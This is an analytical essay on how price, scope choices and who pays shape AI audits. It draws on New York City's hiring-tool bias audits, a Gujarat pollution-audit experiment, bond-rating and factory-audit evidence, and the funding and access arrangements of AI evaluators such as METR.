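In an AI audit, the client and the auditor choose which systems and risks to examine, usually while they negotiate the price. The client can therefore get a cheaper audit by agreeing to a contract that covers less, without anyone working faster or skipping a step. Questions left out of the contract are harder to notice than planned tests that the auditor skips, because only the skipped tests leave a gap in the working papers.

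### From quote to certificate

An auditor can't sensibly quote a fixed price for an open question, such as whether a company's AI is safe. The auditor also pays for any overrun, so it has good reason to define the work tightly. Suppose a bidder thinks there is a 30% chance that checking how a hiring tool treats older applicants would take ten extra days, at $800 a day. Including that question adds $2,400 to its expected cost, so a rival who leaves it out can bid $2,400 less.

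Suppose an employer uses three AI tools in hiring, one to rank résumés, one to score video interviews and one to chat with applicants. The local rule requires an audit for bias by sex and race, and the employer asks two firms for quotes. The first quotes $18,000, for twelve days at $1,500 a day, to examine all three tools for bias by age as well as sex and race. The second quotes $6,000 for four days on the résumé tool alone. If the employer's lawyer thinks that only the résumé tool falls under the rule, both offers meet it, and a purchasing manager would struggle to justify the extra $12,000.

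The cheaper firm wins the contract, which covers one tool, one set of records and two kinds of bias. The auditor then notices that applicants over fifty tend to score lower. The contract doesn't cover age, so the auditor offers to investigate for another $4,000. The manager who has to approve this would be paying to learn something that could help a rejected applicant sue the company. If the manager says no, the auditor can do the work unpaid or drop it.

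The employer then publishes the results for the résumé tool, which all look acceptable. An applicant who reads them learns that an outside firm audited the company's hiring AI and found no problem. The published figures are all correct, but they leave out the other two tools and the pattern by age.

Desai describes a similar risk for AI developers, whose customers may mistake a favourable report on a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. She also warns that a developer who dislikes a finding may push to narrow the scope, so it can keep shrinking after the parties sign the contract. The developers' pledge to the White House doesn't prevent this, because it calls for outside assessment without defining who is qualified to do it or what independence requires.

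No published study seems to have followed AI audits from quote to report, so it is unclear how often all of these steps happen together.

### What can be cut

| What the client cuts | The cheaper version | What a reader of the report can see |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | The main product, without internal or customer-specific versions | The name of the audited product, but rarely a list of the others |
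| Risks | Bias by sex and race, without age or disability | Results for the tested risks only |
| Period | Three months of records instead of a year | The dates, if the auditor gives them |
| Access | Figures supplied by the vendor, without access to its system | Usually nothing, unless the auditor describes the access |
| Sample size | A hundred applicants instead of two thousand | The number, though few readers can judge whether it is enough |
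| Retesting | No second look after the client changes the system | The date of the audit, but no sign of later changes |

A small sample can make a biased tool look fair. Suppose a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, a ratio of 0.7. If the auditor tests 50 applicants of each sex, the measured ratio will be 0.8 or higher nearly 30% of the time. With 1,000 of each, this happens less than 1% of the time.

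An audit that covers fewer systems can mislead even when the testing is thorough. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer can change a product's behaviour without changing the model, for example by relaxing a filter or giving the model a new tool. Parts that are safe separately may also be unsafe together. A developer could protect its public service well but leave the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) easy to steal, and an auditor hired to examine only the public service would miss this more serious risk.

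### The calculation New York City requires

The best evidence on narrow AI audits comes from New York City's Local Law 144, because employers have to publish the results. Since July 2023, the law has required employers to get a yearly independent bias audit of certain automated tools they use to hire or promote people in the city.

In an example of the required calculation from Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The auditor divides the women's rate by the rate of the most selected group:

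impact ratio for women = (40 ÷ 100) / (50 ÷ 100) = 0.8

The auditor does the same for each racial and ethnic group and for each combination of race and sex. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing it.

For tools that score applicants, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, the middle score among all applicants. This can hide a large gap between groups. Suppose 54 of 100 men and 46 of 100 women score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 46/54, or 0.85. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 15 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 5/15, or 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the median for this reason, since employers set their own cut-offs.

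The law doesn't require auditors to look at age, disability or pregnancy, and it lets them leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Auditors can pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer's published audit may contain little of that employer's own data. The audit also doesn't test whether the tool picks people who turn out to be good at the job.

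Applicants who don't state their race or sex also drop out of the calculation. Suppose 50 more people had applied in the first example without giving their sex. In the worst case, all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, so the women's rate would be 40/150 and their impact ratio 0.53. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Where auditors had disclosed how many, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, or 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others.

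### What employers published

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for audits in autumn 2023 as a job applicant might, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit report and 13 the required notice to applicants.

Most of the other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist" a decision. That roughly means the tool's output outweighs every other factor. Employers judge this for themselves, so two employers using the same product could reach opposite conclusions. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because outsiders can count the employers that comply but not the ones that don't.

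The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later collected a larger set of 116 audits from 44 reports and found that 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the first counts individual ratios and the second counts audits with at least one low ratio. The 386 ratios came from 13 reports, and if the nine low ones were scattered at random, about half of the reports would contain at least one.

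Employers may also have held back the worst results. Several audit firms told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two areas, though the employer may have stopped using the tool.

Some published audits were very weak. About 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected relied on test data instead of data from real applicants. In some audits, the scores came from a random number generator, which would give every group roughly the same result however biased the tool was. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no tool that this auditor had failed.

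The researchers found 2024 versions of only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, and some of these seemed to use data from the same period as the 2023 versions. An employer that reuses old data meets the yearly deadline without learning how the tool behaves now.

### What the auditors said about their work

For *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people involved in these audits between July and December 2023. They report no prices, and no auditor describes losing a job to a cheaper rival. But several auditors first had to persuade clients that the audit was worth the resources, and two firms found broader advice on responsible AI more lucrative than the audits. An audit sold mainly to win other work has little room for extra testing.

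Most employers lease their tools from a vendor, which has no duties under the law and may hold the records that the auditor needs. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get them. On a fixed fee, the auditor bears the cost of the time spent pressing the vendor, so it is cheaper to accept whatever the vendor offers.

The same auditor said the city's guidance left so much room that a dishonest firm could easily pick the records that would give "stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population is about half men and half women. Groves and colleagues also found that the published reports ranged from the bare ratios to much broader assessments of how the company managed its tools.

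The interviewees were volunteers, and the large consulting firms weren't yet doing these audits, so firms that compete hardest on price could be missing from the sample.

### Weak enforcement

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. It found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Its criticisms included inconsistent handling of complaints, little proactive enforcement and inadequate checks on the bias audits themselves, as Timko and Schmidt describe in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

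The city had examined 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 instances of possible non-compliance, according to AI Audits USA, another business in this market. Some companies may account for more than one of these instances.

When the city misses that many problems, ignoring the law is cheap, so auditors in New York compete with the option of buying no audit. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 a day, so thirty days at the lowest rate would cost $15,000. If the city checked every employer but caught only one in 32, the expected fine would be about $470, less than an auditor charges for a day.

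The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The department has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement in general.

### Separating the law's wording from the price

Much of the narrowness comes from the law's wording, which higher fees wouldn't have changed. The city chose the two kinds of bias, the median, the 2% exclusion and the definition that lets employers decide whether they are covered. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed blamed lobbying by AI vendors and large employers for that definition. The Center for Democracy and Technology wrote in September 2026 that the law appears to have been "scoped too narrowly to meaningfully change employer behavior".

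Price has more influence over what the law left open. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The required ratios are also only a minimum. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by practising auditors, argues that mathematical tests alone aren't enough to capture or prevent discrimination. Yet nearly every audit that Gerchick and colleagues reviewed covered only the groups that the law required, although employers could have bought more.

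Price isn't the only possible reason audits stayed at the minimum. Any extra finding of bias could become evidence in a lawsuit, so some employers would turn down a wider audit even if it were free. Some employers paid for an audit and then hid it, and price can't explain why they hid it because they had already spent the money. Price pressure probably kept many audits at the minimum, but nobody has measured how much. Measuring this would require comparing what auditors tested for similar employers that paid different fees.

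### Telling readers how hard the auditor looked

Accountants distinguish between two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance, as in the yearly audit of a listed company, is high but not absolute. The accountant gathers enough evidence to give a positive opinion, such as that the accounts give a fair picture. For limited assurance, as in a review of half-year accounts, the accountant mostly asks questions and compares figures, and concludes only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the accounts are wrong.

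The difference matters because auditors who did very different amounts of work can truthfully write that they found nothing. In the earlier example, an auditor had a 39% chance of finding a serious fault in five days and an 86% chance in twenty. Suppose one system in four has such a fault. After a clean five-day audit, the chance that the system has the fault is still 17%, compared with about 4% after a clean twenty-day audit.

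Brundage and colleagues extend this idea by proposing four audit levels for frontier AI, each with a rough cost and a list of what auditors could still miss.

| Level | Typical time | Access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several model versions through the developer's programming interface, and a few internal documents | Differences between the documents and actual practice, undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
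| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the system's inner workings, samples of training records, internal documents, staff interviews | Problems in whatever they didn't sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Everything about the models, training data, and the right to examine any area | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
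| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues also suggest how auditors might word their conclusions. At the lowest level, an auditor might report finding no evidence, in three weeks of testing through the programming interface, that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That wording includes the length and method of the testing, which would be missing if the auditor wrote only that the model had passed a cybersecurity audit.

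The paper calls its cost estimates very uncertain, and they may be too low for work that uses a lot of computing. METR's six-day investigation used $400,000 of donated credits, which is within the paper's range for an entire audit at the lowest level. A developer that budgeted from these estimates could end up with an auditor who has the right access but can't afford the computing needed to use it.

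The assurance levels show when an auditor had less time or access, but readers still need a list of what the auditor left out, such as models that the developer uses internally. A developer could also buy the lowest level and advertise only that an outside firm had audited it. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each report to state its scope, its level of assurance and the assumptions behind its conclusions.

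### The case for narrow audits

Narrow audits are cheap, and for simple questions they should get cheaper. The audit firm Eticas has built software that runs the tests New York requires, as its employees Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. Low prices also keep assurance affordable for the smaller firms that Desai worries about.

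Buyers may also find more faults for the same money if they spread it across more systems. Five days on each of four faulty systems like the one in the earlier example would reveal about 1.6 faults on average, while twenty days on one of them could reveal at most one.

A second argument for a small, standard test is that buyers can compare the results, but this also requires precise rules. In New York, 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied had at least one impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares each group with the group selected at the highest rate. Auditors had interpreted even this simple formula differently.

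Narrow audits should also be easier for small audit firms to offer, but the evidence is mixed. Gerchick and colleagues counted only 11 auditors, and three of them, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI, produced 56% of the reports. However, all three are specialists rather than large accounting firms.

The argument for spreading the money over several audits is strongest where an audit is quick to set up. If arranging access takes four days for each system, a five-day audit leaves one day for testing, and four such audits would find about 0.4 faults on average. A single twenty-day audit would have sixteen days for testing and an 80% chance of finding the fault in its system, so it would find about twice as many for the same money. A bias audit with clean records probably needs little setup, while an audit of a frontier model needs much more, because the auditor needs secure premises and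 months of access.

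## When the audited company chooses and pays the auditor

When an auditor finds a serious fault, the company paying for the audit may not want it reported and can hire a different auditor next year. Research on pollution audits, bond ratings and factory inspections suggests that this arrangement changes what auditors report.

### When silence pays

Suppose an auditor expects to lose the client if it reports a fault. An auditor that cared only about money would stay silent if:

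value of keeping the client > chance of exposure × penalty

The value of keeping the client is the profit the auditor expects from it in later years. The penalty is what the auditor would lose if its silence became known, such as other clients, its licence or money in a lawsuit. Critics of credit rating agencies make the same argument, according to *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025). They think payment by the rated company distorts ratings to the extent that the agency doesn't fear for its reputation or expect regulators to punish it.

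Suppose two auditors each earn $2 million a year and keep 20% of it as profit. If clients stay for three more years on average, each auditor's clients are together worth $1.2 million in future profit, ignoring discounting. Each auditor then finds a fault at one client. The first auditor's client pays it $100,000 a year, so its fee dependence (the share of its income that comes from that client) is 5%. The second auditor's client pays $800,000 a year, for a fee dependence of 40%. Keeping the client is worth $60,000 to the first auditor and $480,000 to the second.

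If the auditor has a 10% chance of being found out for staying silent, and would then lose all its clients, its expected loss from staying silent is $120,000. The first auditor reports the fault and the second doesn't.

| Chance of exposure | Business lost if exposed | Expected loss from silence | Auditor with 5% fee dependence | Auditor with 40% fee dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | All of it | $120,000 | Reports | Stays silent |
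| 50% | All of it | $600,000 | Reports | Reports |
| 2% | All of it | $24,000 | Stays silent | Stays silent |
| 10% | A quarter | $30,000 | Stays silent | Stays silent |

An auditor that would lose everything if exposed stays silent when the chance of exposure is lower than its fee dependence. Some countries cap the fee dependence of financial auditors, which would keep the second auditor out of this position. But a cap does little when exposure is unlikely or would do the auditor little harm, as in the last two rows. These rows may describe AI auditors best, because they face few lawsuits and there is no public record of failed AI audits.

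The example assumes that a bad report always loses the client. If only half of clients leave, the auditor's expected loss from reporting a fault is halved. The first auditor would then report the fault even in the last row, but only barely, because the break-even point would be $30,000.

Fee dependence can be low for a firm but high for the person who signs the report. In a firm of forty equal partners, a client that brings in 2% of the firm's income could account for 80% of one partner's work. Many people would report a serious fault whatever the consequences for them, and fee dependence describes only how strong the temptation to stay silent is.

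### Shopping for an auditor and paying for the result

A company doesn't need to pressure its auditor if it can choose a lenient one. Suppose nine out of ten auditors would report a certain fault. A company that picked its auditor at random would have a 90% chance of hiring one of them, but a company that asked around could hire the tenth. Making most auditors more honest wouldn't help much if companies could still find a lenient one.

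A company can also buy several audits and publish the best one. If, as in the earlier example, an auditor has a 40% chance of both finding and reporting a fault, a single audit will come back clean 60% of the time. If the company buys three independent audits, at least one will be clean 94% of the time. Cheap audits make this easier, since the company has to pay for all three. Some New York employers already pay for bias audits and don't publish them, although nobody has shown that they then buy a second.

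Contingent fees give the auditor more reason to stay silent about a fault. Suppose the client with 5% fee dependence will pay this year's $100,000 only if the report is clean. The auditor has already done the work, so reporting the fault would lose it the whole fee as well as the $60,000 of future profit. That $160,000 is more than the $120,000 it expects to lose by staying silent, so an auditor that would otherwise have reported the fault doesn't. Accounting rules generally ban contingent fees for audits for this reason.

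If both parties know that the client pays late or disputes the bill after an unfavorable report, the auditor's fee partly depends on its findings, even if the contract doesn't say so.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor comes from Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. The regulator approved the changes to be tested and had staff on the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

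In 1996 the Gujarat High Court began requiring plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who had to visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and send the results to the regulator.

The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, and the regulator hardly used them, even though the scheme had serious safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a plant that didn't submit an audit could lose its water and electricity.

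Audit prices were so low that many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements they reported. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300), and plants in the experiment that stayed under the old system reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average. The researchers estimated that the visits, samples and laboratory tests for a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800).

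The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new audit system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned auditors at random |
| Payment | The plant paid a negotiated price, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
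| Repeat measurements | Very little checking | A second team repeated a random 20% of readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

The second team came from engineering colleges that never audited these plants, so it wasn't competing for the work. The researchers set the accuracy pay by comparing each auditor's readings with the second team's. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

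These changes affected every part of the silence condition. A plant that couldn't choose or drop its auditor had much less to offer in return for silence, although it could still offer a bribe. Repeat measurements raised the chance of exposure. The penalty for cheating probably rose too, since an auditor who was caught could lose access to well-paid work.

Near the end of the second year, the second teams also visited a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. For soot and dust from the boilers, auditors had reported that 93% of the plants met the legal limit and that 73% were just below it, at 75% to 100% of the limit. The second teams found that 59% of the plants exceeded the limit and that only 19% were just below it.

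Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new system. The researchers chose the old-system plants partly to include auditors who also worked under the new system, so the 29% may not be exact for the whole market.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more violations at the plants they didn't depend on for their fees, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement. In Gujarat, at least, auditors' reports changed quickly when their incentives did, although some psychologists had argued that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't be impartial, however hard they try.

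The new system didn't end false reporting. Its auditors still put 39% of soot and dust readings just below the limit, while the second teams put 14% there.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the new-system plants (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for much of the average effect. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

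Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This makes sense because honest reports led plants to clean up where the regulator was likely to punish them. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, over 70% of the regulator's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off utilities, compared with under 10% when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

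The researchers put the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

### What the experiment can't separate

The researchers introduced the first three changes together because they had too few plants to test each one separately, so they can't say how much each contributed.

The higher fee probably wouldn't have improved the audits on its own. It was 21,000 rupees above the average old price, but an auditor who had been making up readings would have had to spend about 26,000 rupees more on travel, samples and laboratory tests to do the work properly. That auditor would have ended up about 5,000 rupees worse off than before by doing honest work, and 21,000 rupees better off by taking the higher fee and still making up readings. Duflo and colleagues expect that without checks, auditors would have kept the extra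 money or passed some of it back to the plants. Like the fixed-fee model, this implies that a higher price leads to better work only if the auditor has another reason to do it.

The other changes might also have failed on their own. A randomly assigned auditor paid only 24,000 rupees couldn't have afforded to do a proper audit. If repeat measurements had been the only change, plants could still have looked for lenient auditors, so a reputation for leniency would still have helped auditors win business.

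There is better evidence on paying auditors for accuracy because that pay started a year later than the rest of the new system. At the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at new-system plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations, with no similar jump under the old system. But the researchers had also just shown each auditor how accurate its first-year readings were, so the jump could partly reflect auditors learning that someone was scoring them.

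The repeat measurements may also have improved accuracy on their own. Auditors reported more accurately soon after the second team visited their old-system clients, though the researchers call this evidence tentative.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of choosing the auditor from the effect of paying it. If plants had paid into a central pool but kept the right to choose, an auditor who reported violations could still have lost clients. Two years may also be too short to show how people would adapt, since the second teams might eventually have colluded with the auditors they were checking.

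### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A change in the bond market comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who read its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave the higher ratings before S&P began charging bond issuers. Afterwards, S&P's ratings rose until the two no longer differed. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the rise, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

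S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. The increase lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved a typical issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. Ratings rose only where S&P could expect higher fees or the borrower was weaker and so had more to gain from a better rating.

Higher ratings aren't necessarily worse, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. Perhaps companies shared more information with an agency they had hired, or the new fees paid for more analysis. On this view, S&P's ratings before 1974 were too low.

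Better information might explain why weaker borrowers gained, since their prospects are harder to judge from outside, but it is less clear why it would favour the bonds that brought in higher fees. Issuer payment could improve analysis on average and also bias ratings in favour of the most valuable customers. A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, which Duflo and colleagues cite, is consistent with that bias. It compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors and found a wider gap between their ratings where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

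Payment by investors can also bias ratings. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which participants' ratings favoured the client's investment position. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors, who might notice a slanted rating. An insurer that paid for AI audits could also prefer findings that justified a higher premium.

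### Who pays for factory audits

Clothing brands and other large companies often require audits of working conditions at the factories that supply them. Either the company or the factory pays for the audit. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 such audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by one large auditing firm. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid.

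Nobody assigned the payer at random, so part of the difference may come from the factories themselves. For example, brands might be more willing to pay when they suspect a problem. But one firm did all the audits, so the difference can't be explained by factories hiring a more lenient firm than brands do.

Auditors also reported fewer violations when a team member had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men. An audit paid for by an independent fund could therefore still miss many violations if the fund sent the same inexperienced team every year.

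Serious failures in this market tend to come to light through disasters. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a factory in Pakistan, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. Weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions.

### How far this applies to AI audits

Certificates and bias audits of AI systems look a lot like Gujarat's old system. The client chooses and pays the auditor, often needs the report mainly to satisfy someone else, and can expect little checking, as in New York. Bias audits are also easy to repeat, because a second team can recalculate the results from the same hiring records. Reforms like Gujarat's would probably improve these audits, although they wouldn't widen what the law requires them to examine.

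Audits of frontier models involve a similar conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues write that developers who share private information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. They call for standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for favourable auditors, and for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, such as a central pool. But three differences make the experiment harder to copy for frontier models.

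There are very few AI auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the study and 34 in the second, but a random draw among three or four AI evaluators would send the same ones back to each developer every few years. The evaluators also have few possible clients. Six developers have pledged to the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. An evaluator that earned all its income in equal shares from those six would depend on each for 17% of it. By the simple rule above, it would be tempted to stay silent whenever the chance of exposure was below 17%.

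A small market may also have advantages. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in concentrated markets have more reputation to protect, but add that recent American history shows reputation isn't enough without oversight. They also suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time if learning about a client takes a lot of work, as it does at an AI developer.

AI developers also have secrets to protect. A second team checking a frontier audit would need the same confidential access as the first, whereas anyone with the right equipment could recheck the emissions from a Gujarat chimney. Each extra team gives attackers another way in, and a developer could reasonably refuse a randomly chosen auditor with weak security.

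The last difference is that an AI audit often produces no physical reading that a second team could repeat. Gujarat limited soot and dust to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and both teams measured them in the same way. AI auditors have no comparable limit for how easily a model may help with a cyberattack, for instance, and two competent teams could test this quite differently.

In one respect, AI audits are easier to check than pollution audits. A factory's emissions can change in the ten days between two visits, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, so a second team could rerun the first team's tests on it. This would catch an auditor who invented or altered results, but not one who noticed something alarming outside the planned tests and left it out. Even if the second team found a new fault, that wouldn't prove the first had hidden it, since they might have honestly missed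 it. An alternative, based on theoretical work by Rahman that Duflo and colleagues mention, would be to secretly plant a fault and see whether the auditor reports it.

Gujarat's auditors also had an easier job than AI auditors do. They mostly had to take a sample and record the true number, so the experiment shows that incentives can make auditors do basic work and report it honestly, but not that incentives can make them better at finding faults that are hard to detect. The plants cleaned up only where they expected to be punished, so an honest report on an AI model may change little if it stays confidential and no regulator acts on it.

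### The allegations about Delve

Delve sits between clients and auditors, selling software that helps companies prepare for security reports such as SOC 2, which AI companies also buy. In *Delve* (2026), published in March, an anonymous writer called Deepdelver accused the company of faking compliance for hundreds of customers and relying on certification mills that operated through front companies. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Deepdelver compared SOC 2 reports allegedly leaked from Delve and said they all used exactly the same words to describe how well one security procedure worked.

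Delve denies the allegations. According to its *Response to Misleading Claims*, only independent, licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final reports, and customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. Delve also argued that templates are normal in the industry and only a starting point. In April its founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, called the posts "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower" (The Tech, MIT's student newspaper, 2026). By then the startup investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its programme, which Kocalar described as "parting ways".

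Identical wording is weak evidence by itself, since companies that adopt the same controls may reasonably get the same description of them. Reports that described tests nobody had carried out would be much stronger evidence.

Whether or not the allegations are true, a platform that refers clients to auditors can make those auditors dependent on it for fees. Suppose an audit firm has 100 clients that each provide 1% of its income, and 60 of them came through one platform. A cap on the share of income from any one client wouldn't affect the firm, but it could lose 60% of its income if the platform stopped recommending it after a few bad reports. Customers who bring their own auditor avoid this problem. Others could ask the auditor how much of its work comes from the platform.

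## Evaluators funded by donors or given free computing

METR charges developers nothing for evaluating their models, so a developer that dislikes a finding has no fee to withhold. Several other non-profit evaluators also rely mainly on donations. But developers decide which evaluators can access their models, and they often supply the computing as well.

### Who pays METR

METR gets most of its money from donors, including several foundations, the UK government's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it turns down donations from employees of frontier developers.

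METR's rule on donations from AI company employees used to be looser. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as they made up less than half of its funding. Under that rule, employees of the companies it evaluated could have supplied nearly half of its funding.

In its *Progress Report* (2025), METR told donors that it could use about $5 million in 2026 for each of three lines of work, or $15 million in total. It raised $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, nearly five times that amount, although some of the money may be for later years.

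Donor-funded evaluators can also come to depend on one donor. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists over $26 million in 2026 from one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving, to Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures progress in AI. It is less clear who pays Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, or SecureBio, a biosecurity research group. Non-profits can charge for their work, so non-profit status doesn't show who pays.

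### Free computing as payment

Developers also give METR free tokens, which METR calls "significant" without putting a value on them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that an evaluator that takes free tokens isn't financially independent, because tokens are the main product AI companies sell.

This objection is stronger for some tokens than for others. OpenAI gave METR $400,000 of credits to analyse the records of the Hugging Face attack. Because METR used them to examine OpenAI's own agents, the credits were more like a company opening its books to an accountant than paying one. But Barnes wrote that several developers also gave METR free access for research outside any particular evaluation. METR would otherwise have had to pay for that access, so those tokens work much like a donation.

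The sums can be large for a non-profit. Ten investigations a year on the scale of the Hugging Face one would use $4 million of credits, over a quarter of the $15 million that METR said it could use in 2026.

Donors could pay for the computing instead. Epoch AI's grants from Coefficient Giving include $600,000 for computing, which would cover one investigation of that size. Much of the money would still go to a developer, but as an ordinary paying customer, the evaluator would not owe the developer a favour.

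A simpler improvement would be for evaluators to publish what their free tokens are worth. The *Financial Transparency* page of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, values the access it received from OpenAI in 2026 at $120,000. If evaluators did this for each developer, readers could work out how much an evaluator depended on each one, as they can with fees.

Free computing helps evaluators test in more depth because they don't need to limit their use of it to save money. Instead, the developer limits how much they can use, as OpenAI did for METR's team.

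### Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place outside evaluators inside the company. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, normally, the architecture of its models. The six must also keep their work separate from the rest of METR.

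Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers.

| Tier | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What a narrow study needs, as decided by Anthropic | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than in tier 1 | Its findings without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in set categories, and the evaluator can say whether it thinks they were justified |
| 3 (METR) | About what an employee sees, including training and the working of safeguards | The same as in tier 2 |

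According to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (Mercer, 2026), Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into one of the categories. METR can't appeal the decision, but it can tell readers what access it had.

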